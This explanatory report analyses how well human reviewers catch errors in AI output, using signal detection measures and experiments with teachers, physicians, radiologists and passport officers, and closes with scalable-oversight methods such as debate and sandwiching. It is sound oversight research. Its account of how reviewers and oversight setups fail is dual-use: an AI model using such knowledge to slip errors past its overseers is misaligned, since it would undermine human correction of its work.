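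A hit rate can mislead when it is reported without a false alarm rate. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, planted errors in restaurant recommendations and had five AI models review them. The models caught at least 99% of the errors on average, whatever else they were shown. One model would have looked almost perfect on hit rate alone, but it wrongly rejected 58% of the correct recommendations. This rose to 96% when the recommendations came with a detailed account of how someone had supposedly checked them. Because the reviewers were AI models, these figures don't carry over to people.

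When a reviewer rejected a wrong recommendation, Chen and colleagues also recorded whether it had named the requirement that the recommendation violated. This check is worth copying in tests of people. If Falk rejects a planted draft because of a misspelt street name and never notices the back payment, counting only rejections would score a hit for an error she missed.

Perfect scores need a small adjustment, because z(100%) is infinite. Under the rule Tatasciore and colleagues used, a reviewer who caught 20 of 20 planted errors would count as having caught 19.5, or 97.5%.

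### Two reviewers with the same override rate

In a hypothetical example, an AI system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 200 are wrong, and two reviewers each check all of them. Reviewer A has a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 1%, while Reviewer B has a hit rate of 20% and a false alarm rate of 2.22%.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs caught | 160 | 40 |
| Wrong outputs missed | 40 | 160 |
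| Correct outputs wrongly changed | 98 | 218 |
| Correct outputs approved | 9,702 | 9,582 |
| Total overrides | 258 | 258 |
| Override rate | 2.58% | 2.58% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.7 | 1.4 |

For reviewer A, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(1%) is −2.33, so d′ is 0.84 + 2.33, or about 3.2. For reviewer B, z(20%) is −0.84 and z(2.22%) is −2.01, so d′ is −0.84 + 2.01, or about 1.2. B misses four times as many errors as A, although both logged 258 overrides. A third reviewer who overrode 258 outputs at random would catch about five errors.

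Reviewers who differ in their ability to detect errors can have the same override rate. That rate equals eh + (1−e)f, where e is the base rate of errors, h is the share of wrong outputs the reviewer overrides, and f is the share of correct outputs the reviewer overrides. An auditor who has only the override rate has one equation with three unknowns, and learning the base rate would still leave two.

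The criterion helps in choosing a remedy. B is more reluctant to object than A, but telling B to be stricter would mostly produce false alarms. With a d′ of 1.2, B could catch 160 errors only by also changing about 37% of the correct outputs, or about 3,600 of them. B needs to get better at telling correct outputs from wrong ones, through training, a better screen or more careful checking.

### When review makes the results worse

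A reviewer can introduce errors as well as remove them. Assume for now that the reviewer corrects every error they catch, and that every correct output they change becomes wrong. The share of outputs that are wrong after review is then:

e(1−h) + (1−e)f

The errors left after review are the ones the reviewer missed plus the ones the reviewer introduced into correct outputs. Reviewer A leaves 40 + 98 = 138 errors, or 1.38% of the outputs, compared with 2% before review. Reviewer B leaves 160 + 218 = 378 errors, or 3.78%, almost twice as many as if the organisation had sent everything out unchecked.

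Review makes the results worse when the final share is larger than e:

e(1−h) + (1−e)f > e

Subtracting e from both sides and rearranging gives:

(1−e)f > eh

The left side is the share of all outputs that the reviewer makes wrong, and the right side is the share that the reviewer corrects. Review therefore helps only if more than half of the overrides fall on outputs that were wrong. For A, 62% of overrides do, and for B, 16%. In one possible reading of Falk's log, she overrode 36 wrong drafts and 36 correct ones, and the AI had made 180 errors. On these assumptions, 180 families would still have got a wrong decision after her review, though not all the same ones.

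An auditor can use this condition without a full test by re-deciding only the 258 overridden cases and counting how many of the original outputs were wrong. That count would show whether the review helped on balance, but not whether the reviewer had missed 40 errors or 160.

Dividing the condition by ef shows that review makes things worse when h/f is smaller than (1−e)/e. At a base rate of 2%, the hit rate therefore has to be more than 49 times the false alarm rate for review to help. The ratio is 80 for A and nine for B, so only A helps. If the AI improves and errs in only 0.5% of its outputs, the ratio has to exceed 199, and A no longer meets the requirement. Of 10,000 outputs, 50 would then be wrong. A would miss ten of them and spoil about 100 correct ones, leaving more than twice as many errors as the AI made. An improvement in the AI can thus make a good reviewer harmful even if the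 reviewer performs as well as before, though people may also change how they check when errors become rare.

The assumption that every false alarm spoils a correct output is usually too pessimistic. When Falk objects to a correct draft, she may reread the file and reach the same decision, so the office loses only her time. The assumption that every error caught is corrected is too optimistic, because a reviewer can notice that something is wrong and still put in the wrong amount. If the reviewer properly corrects a share k of the errors caught and spoils a share s of the correct outputs objected to, the formula becomes e(1−hk) + (1−e)fs.

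*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of errors in US food assistance payments, likewise separates noticing an error from correcting it. The roles are partly reversed, since the AI flags possible errors and a person corrects them. With the AI's detection rate held at 80%, reviewing flagged cases alone brought 17 jurisdictions to the study's target when reviewers corrected 60% of the real errors flagged, and 21 when they corrected all of them. Failed corrections also took up reviewers' time. A test that ends when the reviewer presses "reject" would not measure whether the reviewer can correct the error.

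The formula also gives every error the same weight. A wrong refusal can leave a family without its home, while a wrongly rejected draft may take up forty minutes of the office's time. When errors differ this much in harm, a reviewer who raises many false alarms can still be worth having. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) also counts the cost of review. In its model, review is worthwhile only if it reduces the probability of an error by more than the cost of one review divided by the loss from one error. Reviewer A reduces the probability by 0.62 percentage points, so the loss from an error must be at least 160 times the cost of a review. At seven minutes per review, that is about 19 hours of work. The total loss from a wrong refusal is very probably greater than that, but the loss from a wrong font in a letter is not. Reviewer B adds errors,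 so if all errors count equally, B's reviews are not worthwhile however large the loss from an error is.

### What a reviewer needs in order to catch an error

A low hit rate does not explain why the reviewer missed the errors. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) also treats monitoring as signal detection, and says that to monitor successfully, the reviewer must have the right information, notice the relevant cues in it and interpret them correctly. To intervene, the reviewer must also be able to act, and the action must be feasible in the circumstances.

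For Falk, this means having the bank statement, noticing the unusual deposit in it and recognising it as a back payment. Poor screen design, too little time, gaps in training or inattention could keep her from noticing the deposit. Gaube and colleagues say that prior beliefs, experience and the perceived downsides of errors and interventions shape the interpretation, so how she interprets the deposit depends on her criterion as well as her knowledge of the rules.

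A reviewer who detects an error then has to act on it. Gaube and colleagues include authority, skill, willingness, a correct understanding of the situation, and coordination with others who share the task under capability. Feasibility covers whether a suitable intervention exists at that moment and how much effort, cost and risk it involves.

An error gets through if any of these five things goes wrong. If they were independent and each went right nine times in ten, Falk would stop only 59% of the errors.

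Several of these conditions depend more on the system than on the person. In two online experiments reported in *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* (2024), participants checked information that an AI had extracted. How well they detected errors changed significantly with what they learned before the task and how the screen presented the information. Detection also depends on the errors themselves. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026), about 200 people per algorithm judged pairs of faces selected by four commercial face recognition algorithms. They were worse at detecting the algorithms' errors at settings that allow more false matches, and with one of the algorithms they were more inclined to accept two faces as the same person. A d′ therefore describes a reviewer working with a particular system on particular errors.

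*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) draws on philosophy, law, psychology and computer science to give four conditions for an overseer to reliably reduce risk. The first is causal power, which means that the overseer can change the system or its effects, for example with a working stop button. The second is epistemic access, or sufficient knowledge of the situation, including which action would reduce the risk. The third is self-control, the ability to decide on any available course of action and follow through with it. The fourth is fitting intentions, which means that the overseer must want to reduce the risk.

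The two lists overlap substantially. Epistemic access covers roughly what Gaube and colleagues divide into availability, detection and interpretation. Their finer division is more useful to a tester because it distinguishes a bank statement that was missing from one that the reviewer misunderstood. Causal power corresponds to having authority and a feasible intervention.

The lists differ more on attention and motivation. Gaube and colleagues classify lapses of attention as a problem of detecting information, and willingness as part of capability. Sterz and colleagues treat both as separate conditions. They say an overseer lacks self-control in the relevant sense if the job is so dull that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering, which puts the fault mainly in the job. They also argue that an overseer is effective exactly when he or she is morally responsible and has fitting intentions.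 On this view, an office that makes attention practically impossible cannot pass the responsibility to Falk by putting her name on the approvals.

Both frameworks help a tester decide what to look at after a miss, but neither measures how many errors anyone catches. If the software records which documents Falk opened, the tester can separate the errors she missed without opening the bank statement from those she missed with it open. For the second group, the tester can point to the deposit afterwards and ask her what it is. If she answers correctly, she knows the rule and probably overlooked the line.

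### How detection depends on checking effort

A skilled reviewer who barely looks may do no better than an unskilled one who looks carefully. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* models this by multiplying the reviewer's capability by the number of inspection steps. The total precision of the evidence is this product plus the precision from any evidence that exists anyway and from any automated checker. If nearly all the precision comes from the reviewer, quadrupling the number of steps doubles d′. At a false alarm rate of 1%, a reviewer with Reviewer B's sensitivity would then go from catching about 12% of errors to about 50%. This is a theoretical result, and real reviewers may well gain less from rereading the same page.

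Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, uses a simpler model from the theory of search. If an error is present, the probability of finding it within V minutes of checking is:

s(V) = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

Here e is the mathematical constant 2.718, not the base rate, and κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find an error. Suppose Falk needs five minutes on average to find a misread back payment. In the seven minutes she has per draft, she would find 75% of them. A quota of 300 drafts a day would leave her 84 seconds per draft, enough to find 24%. In fifteen seconds she would find only 5%. Each additional minute increases the share she finds by less than the one before.

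Lijo then asks how long a reviewer should check, given that checking takes time and a missed error takes up time later. The reviewer should not check at all if the AI's error rate is below κ divided by the extra time lost when an error gets through instead of being repaired at once. In Lijo's example, κ is five minutes, and an error takes up ten minutes if repaired at once and ten hours if it gets through, so the threshold is about 0.85%. The reviewer should check each draft for about 12 minutes if the AI errs in 10% of its drafts, and for about four minutes if it errs in 2%. In both cases, about 0.85% of the drafts go out with an error. On this model, a better AI saves the reviewer time but does not make the final work more accurate until its error rate falls below the threshold.

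The result depends on the reviewer knowing the AI's true error rate. A reviewer who thinks the AI is ten times more reliable than it is would spend about 12 minutes less checking each draft and let through ten times as many errors. These figures assume the AI errs often enough for some checking to remain worthwhile. The model also leaves out false alarms and allows only one error per draft, so it describes only the hit rate.

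Lijo tested parts of the model on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, rather than on people. The reviewer checked short briefs drafted by a smaller Claude model. Each brief contained nine figures from three companies' quarterly accounts, and Lijo planted one wrong figure in some of the briefs. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and nine lookups were enough to check the whole brief. Lijo set the number of lookups in advance and tested each number on 25 briefs that contained an error.

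| Lookups allowed | Planted errors caught | Predicted by the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 32% | 28% |
| 3 | 48% | 62% |
| 9 | 100% | 95% |

The predictions follow from Lijo's estimate that κ was 3.1 lookups. The curve fitted somewhat better than a straight line, but it was too high at three lookups and too low at nine, where the reviewer had checked everything. Such a complete search is rarely possible with bank statements. The reviewer tended to choose a suspicious line first, so the first lookup hit the wrong figure 32% of the time, compared with 15% expected from a random choice. Detection also depended heavily on the kind of error. Across all the conditions with at least one lookup, the reviewer caught 89% of the figures copied from another company, but only 44% to 67% of errors of the other kinds.

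In another experiment, the reviewer chose how much to check. The true error rate was 30%, but Lijo told the reviewer that it was 3%. The reviewer then looked up nothing for 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. When Lijo gave it the true rate, it always checked and no errors got through. A warning to treat the 3% as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews with the warning, the reviewer called the figure unverified and then looked up nothing.

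The AI reviewer corrected the figure in all 20 cases where it looked at a line that exposed the error. All 16 errors that got through came from reviews in which it had not looked at such a line. It could evidently recognize the errors, and missed them because it did not look. The experiment gives no estimate of how much people would check, because Lijo had written the costs of checking and of errors into the reviewer's instructions, and the reviewer did not get tired or have a queue of families waiting. It does show how a tester can distinguish failing to look at the evidence from failing to recognize an error, by recording what the reviewer opened.

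A d′ measured in ordinary work reflects both ability and effort. A reviewer who never opens the bank statement gets much the same impression from wrong and correct drafts, which lowers her d′. The criterion measures only her willingness to object to something she has noticed. If Falk's d′ is 3.2 when she knows she is being tested and 1.2 on similar drafts in a blind test, she can recognise the errors but is probably not checking for them in her daily work. Another course on the income rules is therefore unlikely to help.

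## Experiments in which professionals check faulty AI output

Falk's manager has no test results for her, but researchers have tested people in several other professions on AI output with known errors. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports one of the largest of these experiments, with 1,339 working teachers in Greece.

Each teacher saw one piece of student work with a suggested score of 5 out of 10. A list marked each of the student's five answers as correct or incorrect. About half of the teachers saw work with four correct answers, which deserved an 8, so the suggested score was too harsh. The others saw work with one correct answer, which deserved a 2, so the score was too lenient. The researchers also chose at random whether to tell each teacher that the score came from a human colleague or from an AI grading system.

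The teachers then gave their own grades, and the researchers measured how far each grade was from the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 in place would be three points off.

| Suggested score | Average distance, "human" label | Average distance, "AI" label | Effect of the AI label after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.39 | 1.59 | 0.30 points further off |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.94 | 1.82 | No significant difference |

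When the score was too harsh, the AI label increased the distance by 22% after adjustment for the teachers' subject, county and personal characteristics. The raw averages differ by only 14%. When the score was too lenient, the estimate was so imprecise that the experiment could have missed an equally large effect. However, in a combined analysis, the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient scores.

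The effect of the label is fairly small. A student who deserved an 8 would have ended up with about 6.4 under the AI label and 6.6 under the human one, if few teachers went above 8. The teachers' performance under either label is more worrying. On average, they left about half of the harsh error in place and more than 60% of the lenient one. They did not need to know the subject to see that the score was wrong, because someone had already marked the answers and they only had to add up the marks.

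Some of these teachers may have noticed the error and given a weak student a 4 out of kindness. Several commented that they take illness, learning difficulties or a hard family situation into account when grading. The effect of the label remained when the researchers moved the fair grade up or down by a point. But no teacher graded the work without a suggested score, so the experiment cannot show how much of the remaining error came from the suggestion. No teacher saw a correct suggested score either, so neither the false alarm rate nor d′ can be calculated. The stakes were also low, since each teacher graded one exercise in a survey and the researchers gave €0.50 to charity for each completed response.

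Goulas and colleagues think teachers take strictness as a sign of competence. In their analysis, the grader's perceived ability accounts for 73% of the label's effect on harsh scores. They call this evidence suggestive because they asked about ability only after the teachers had seen the label and graded the work. It is also somewhat at odds with their finding that teachers rated the AI as less able than the human colleague even when the score was harsh.

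The label had a clear effect on teachers who were younger, more highly qualified or more technologically confident, and no detectable effect on their counterparts. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, a summary from one author's university, says these teachers were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. But the margins of error overlap for some of the comparisons, including age, and the paper itself advises caution. The effect did not vary significantly with teaching experience.

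### Doctors given flawed drafts and flawed advice

Falk has to find errors in a page of text, which is harder than correcting a single score. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes a study in which Biro and colleagues (2025) gave physicians a similar task. Twenty primary care physicians from the Baltimore-Washington area reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients and could edit each one before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained serious errors. One misspelt the name of a medicine, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

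In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians reviewed AI drafts that contained four errors. At least 13 of them missed each error, and the average physician missed two thirds of the flawed drafts. Only five noticed the ketoacidosis error, and only one corrected all four. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

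Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each flawed draft unedited. At least 65% missed the error, so at least 20% must have edited the draft without correcting the error. The log in Falk's office would record these edits as overrides.

No physicians in the experiment answered the same messages without AI drafts, so it cannot show how many would have missed the blood clot anyway. The one-third figure is also rough because it comes from only 20 physicians and four errors. Biro and colleagues suspect that the 14 sound drafts made the physicians less vigilant. If so, physicians might do even worse in practice with an AI that makes mistakes in fewer than four out of 18 drafts.

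*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan. The 44 physicians in the trial each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Half, the comparison group, received ChatGPT's recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

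Assessors who did not know each physician's group scored the diagnostic reasoning. The average score was 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, and the adjusted difference was 14 points. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

These averages seem to cover all six cases, so they understate the harm in the three where the advice was flawed. If both groups did equally well on the other three, physicians given flawed advice got about 62% of those cases right. That figure doesn't exactly measure how often they detected the errors, because a physician could reach the right diagnosis without ever reading the wrong advice. *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT.

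Physicians in the trial were still susceptible to bad advice after a 20-hour course. Under the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, every physician took the course, so the trial cannot show whether it helped.

The follow-up, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), tested a way to reduce this bias. Seventy-two physicians with AI training worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three of the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, an accuracy rating derived from three other language models and shown with a coloured traffic light. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the physicians who didn't see this information, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9 points.

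The physicians may have checked more carefully when the light was red, or they may just have followed the light because it was right more often than the recommendations. To find out, a tester could show some flawed recommendations with a green light and see whether physicians still caught them.

### Reviewers who rely on their own judgment

*EduPanel* (2026) describes a system of three AI agents that rate videos of teaching. The researchers planted errors among the system's ratings and asked experts how much they agreed with each rating. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. They caught 29% of the ratings that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off.

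The experts also had their own ratings, which they could revise after seeing the AI's. They rarely did, and improved a rating in only 16% of cases where the AI was right. Reviewers who hold to their own judgment are harder to mislead, but they also benefit less from a good AI.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public in an identification task. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's recommendation. Cadets abandoned their answer for a wrong one from the AI 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public.

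Both rates are low compared with the physicians' miss rate, perhaps partly because the participants answered first. But the measure leaves out anyone who had already made the same mistake as the AI. The cadets were also still in training, and they differ from the public in many ways besides military knowledge. Falk could copy the procedure by deciding each application before she opened the draft, though using AI would then save little of her time.

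In an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, professionals also relied largely on their own judgment rather than the AI's, but the result was less reassuring. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan, based on the applicants' gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers under time pressure or decided how much of a loan to pay back. The researchers paid the professionals according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

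Of the professionals, 460 chose without AI. Another 474 got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 got advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

Even when the AI's output clearly favored one applicant, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, slightly above chance. They followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one. Gaudeul and colleagues call this reluctance to use a machine's advice "algorithm aversion", which is the opposite of automation bias.

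The discriminatory advice still influenced the outcome. The professionals tended to favour women without AI, but discriminated against women and against Italians with the generic AI. The fair AI removed the bias against men but not the bias over nationality. The professionals' rejections of the AI's advice were not aimed at the discrimination, so their rejection rate alone could make them look more vigilant than they were.

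The experiment does not give a hit rate, because an "error" here is a discriminatory recommendation, which could still correctly predict how the applicant would perform. The generic AI predicted performance better than the fair one, and most participants would have earned more by following either AI than by deciding for themselves. Correcting the discrimination could therefore cost them money. Participants already knew about the bias, so the experiment tested whether they would correct a known fault and provides little evidence about whether they could have found a hidden one.

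In interviews, 13 of the participants said that at work they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and they asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. The EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes from the study that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. This seems right for overseers whose pay depends on something other than preventing discrimination. The result might be different if their employer clearly told them to remove discrimination and rewarded them for it.

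*Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites work by Ji and others reporting that developers skip critical review of AI-written code and rate it as more secure than human-written code, despite evidence to the contrary. It also cites a test by Wessling in which 45% of AI-generated code samples failed security checks. These findings suggest that AI-generated code contains many flaws and that programmers do not review it carefully, but they do not measure what share of the flaws a programmer would find. Programming would be a convenient field for testing that ability, because automated checks could identify many kinds of bug and give a standard for scoring reviewers.

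### Radiologists and passport officers

Studies in radiology and passport control tested experts' ability to oversee and correct algorithmic input before Goulas and colleagues did, although Goulas and colleagues describe their study as the first experimental evidence on the subject.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate them on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each mammogram and believed it came from a new AI product. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) explains that the first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

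| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced group was more than twice as good as the least experienced at resisting it. A hospital that checked its radiologists only on cases where the AI was right would therefore wrongly conclude that experience hardly mattered.

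Dratsch and colleagues compared readings made with correct suggestions to readings made with wrong ones, but did not compare either with unaided reading. Some of the fall in accuracy may therefore come from losing the help of a correct suggestion, and some from being misled by a wrong one. The suggestions were also simulated, and were wrong far more often than a hospital would normally accept.

Other work shows that wrong advice can be worse than no advice. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites a study in which wrong prompts from detection software made readers miss cancers they had found without it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice raised their chance of a right decision tenfold, while wrong advice made them significantly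 less accurate than they were without AI.

The passport studies show most directly that a person can hold a reviewing job without being good at it. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching*, tested officers at the Sydney passport office on a normal working day. The tests didn't use AI, but they measured the skill officers need to check a face recognition system's work.

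In the first test, students walked up to the desks of 30 officers, who had ten seconds to compare each student with a photograph on a screen. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed someone else and rejected 6% of the valid ones. If accepting a false photograph counts as a miss, their hit rate was 86% and their d′ was about 2.6. The task was easier than their ordinary work in some ways, because the photographs were only a few days old and the impostors came from a small and varied group of students.

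About two years later, 27 officers and 38 students compared pairs of photographs taken further apart. The officers took much longer over each decision but were not significantly more accurate than the students overall, though they had a small advantage in one of four conditions. On a standard face-matching test, 30 officers averaged 79%, against 81% in the general population.

The officers had spent almost nine years in the job on average, and all but three had taken a short course in comparing faces. Length of employment did not predict accuracy in any of the tests, but some officers scored 100% while others scored below 70% on tasks where guessing would give 50%. White and colleagues point out that passport officers have little chance to learn from experience because they rarely find out whether their decisions were right, and the same is true of Falk.

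A year later, in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested officers on the output of an algorithm. Face recognition software compared an applicant's photograph with more than a million passport photographs and listed the eight most similar faces. At work, an officer who finds the applicant on such a list under another name may have uncovered a fraud. The researchers put an older photograph of the applicant into half of the lists and asked participants to find it or say that it was not there.

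In the first experiment, students gave the right answer for 45% of the adult applicants and 39% of the children. The second experiment compared 24 officers who review such lists in their daily work with 48 untrained people, and the two groups performed about equally well. Seven facial examiners, who make detailed comparisons in cases of suspected fraud, beat both groups by 20 percentage points.

The examiners had worked at the passport office for 4.3 years on average, compared with 8.2 years for the ordinary officers, though two of them had long experience at other agencies. Time at the passport office therefore did not explain their advantage. They had more training, spent much more of their day comparing faces, and had got into a specialist team. The experiment cannot separate these possible causes, and it included only seven examiners.

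White and colleagues argued that passport offices should select people for this work by ability. *Improving face identification with specialist teams* (2018), a later study with the Australian Passport Office, took up that idea, using two sets of 80 application photographs to investigate which staff should review the software's lists and how to choose them. An office can therefore use a capability test to choose reviewers of AI output as well as to audit current ones.

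### Do expertise, training and labels help?

Expertise in the task itself usually helps reviewers detect errors. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than beginners, and facial examiners did better than ordinary officers. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often. Years in a job predict performance much less well, judging by the passport officers and the teachers. Feedback may explain part of the difference, since a radiologist sometimes learns from a biopsy whether a reading was right.

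The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) gives a more optimistic picture of experts. Nine of the studies it collected found automation bias and four did not. Those four all tested domain experts on tasks that matched their work, and three other studies with this design found much weaker signs of the bias. Many of the rest recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The survey suggests these workers had no incentive to review the AI's advice properly.

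This is a fair criticism of experiments with online workers, but it does not explain why most of Biro's physicians and Dratsch's radiologists, who were qualified and doing familiar tasks, missed most of the errors. They could have been careless because no patient would suffer. At work they would have more reason to check, but they might also have less time for each case.

The evidence for short courses is weak. The passport officers' course taught them to compare faces feature by feature, but they did no better than students who had not taken it. White and colleagues see more promise in training in which people learn after each decision whether they were right, although improvements so far have been modest. For Falk, this would mean practice drafts with the answers shown afterwards, which her two-day course may not have included.

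Telling reviewers that the output comes from an AI has no consistent effect. The teachers deferred more to scores labelled as AI only when those scores were too harsh. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* describes an earlier experiment led by Gaube in which people wrote all of the advice, but researchers labelled some of it as AI-generated. Wrong advice reduced accuracy under either label. How readily reviewers accept any answer already on the screen is probably a bigger concern for an office than whether they trust machines more than colleagues.

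In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (2018), participants judged whether pairs of faces matched. Each pair had a label that called it a match, called it a mismatch or left the question open. Participants were generally less accurate when the label was wrong than when it left the question open.

General warnings don't seem to solve the problem either. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review for sonographers, clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong AI advice even when they knew the system was unreliable. The AI in the Joint Research Centre's experiment led professionals to discriminate even though they knew it could. The traffic lights in the follow-up trial may have worked better because they showed physicians which cases to doubt. A warning that the AI is sometimes wrong doesn't help Falk decide which of sixty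 drafts a day to check first.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions while annotating data. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, and also when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. The participants were not necessarily professionals, but forty minutes of paperwork for each rejection could discourage Falk in the same way.

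### Why the hit rates cannot be averaged

The experiments that give a hit rate, or something close to it, produced very different figures:

| Reviewers | What counted as catching an error | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists (Dratsch's experiment) | Giving the correct rating despite a wrong suggestion | 20% to 46%, depending on experience |
| Primary care physicians (Biro's experiment) | Removing the error from the message | About 33% |
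| Experts on teaching videos | Disagreeing with the AI's rating | 44% |
| AI-trained physicians | Making the correct diagnosis despite flawed advice | About 62%, on the assumption above |
| Passport officers in the live test, without AI | Rejecting a photograph of someone else | 86% |

Averaging 33%, 44% and 86% gives 54%, which would not describe any of the three groups or predict how a fourth would perform. The researchers also defined catching an error differently. Experts counted as catching one if they disagreed with the AI's rating, even if they changed nothing, while physicians who doubted a draft but sent it anyway counted as missing the error.

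Even within one experiment, the average depends on which errors the researchers planted. With the same ability, the experts on teaching videos would have caught about 55% of the errors if all had been four points in size, and about 29% if all had been two points. The radiologists' average also depends on how many beginners took part.

The passport officers also had a lower false alarm rate. They wrongly rejected 6% of the valid photographs, while the experts on teaching videos objected to 10% of the correct ratings. So the officers were better at distinguishing errors from correct items on their task, not just more willing to object. A hit rate alone isn't enough to compare Biro's physicians in this way.

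Finally, errors were much more common than in most real work. Four of the 18 drafts that the physicians reviewed contained errors, and the AI was wrong on 12 of the 40 mammograms in the main part of the radiologists' test. White and colleagues put a matching face into half of their lists because they had limited time with the officers, although they knew such matches are very rare in practice. If the housing office's AI is wrong in 2% of its drafts, about one of the sixty drafts Falk sees each day contains an error. People may well search differently when they rarely find anything.

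## Experiments with AI output that reviewers could not produce themselves

Teachers, radiologists and passport officers can do the work they check, but some reviewers can't. Suppose an applicant for housing support sends in a divorce settlement in Lithuanian, which Irene Falk doesn't read, and the AI summarises it for her. According to the summary, the former husband pays €400 a month, but in the original the payments ended last year. Correct and wrong summaries look the same to Falk, so her d′ is close to zero however hard she tries.

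Researchers who expect AI systems to become more capable than their overseers call this problem scalable oversight. They study methods meant to let a weaker judge, which may be a person or a smaller AI that the researchers trust, evaluate a stronger system. One method is debate, in which two AIs argue for opposite answers in front of the judge. Another is critique, in which an AI points out possible flaws in a solution.

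To test such a method, researchers pick questions that experts have answered but that the judges mostly cannot answer. An AI proposes an answer, the judges decide whether to believe it, and the researchers score those decisions against the experts' answers. They call this setup "sandwiching" when the AI is more capable than the judges but less capable than the experts.

The results depend heavily on what researchers compare the method with. In many experiments, they instruct the AI to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees with it scores 50%. In a more realistic comparison, called "open consultancy", the AI argues for the answer it rates best, as it would in actual use. If it is right 75% of the time, a judge who approves everything scores 75%, and a review that scores lower is worse than no review.

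### Judges who defer to the AI

In a 2022 experiment led by Samuel Bowman, people who talked to a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. Bowman's team thought that cross-examining the model had helped. But Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reexamined the transcripts in *Confirmation Bias* and found that, on factual questions, people who answered correctly had sent the model fewer messages on average (4.5) than those who answered incorrectly (5.6). Accuracy was highest when people had sent no messages.

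Recchia and colleagues suspect that people answered the questions they knew and copied the model on the rest. In a hypothetical set of two-choice questions, a person who knows 30% of the answers and guesses the rest scores 65%, while the AI scores 75% on every kind of question. If the person copies the AI instead of guessing, they score 82.5%, more than either scores alone, without evaluating any of the AI's answers. This advantage over the AI disappears if the AI knows everything the person knows.

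The transcripts are inconclusive, because people may have talked longer about harder questions. Bowman's participants also beat the model on questions about long stories that they had no time to read. Copying can hardly explain that result, and the length of the conversation made no significant difference on those questions.

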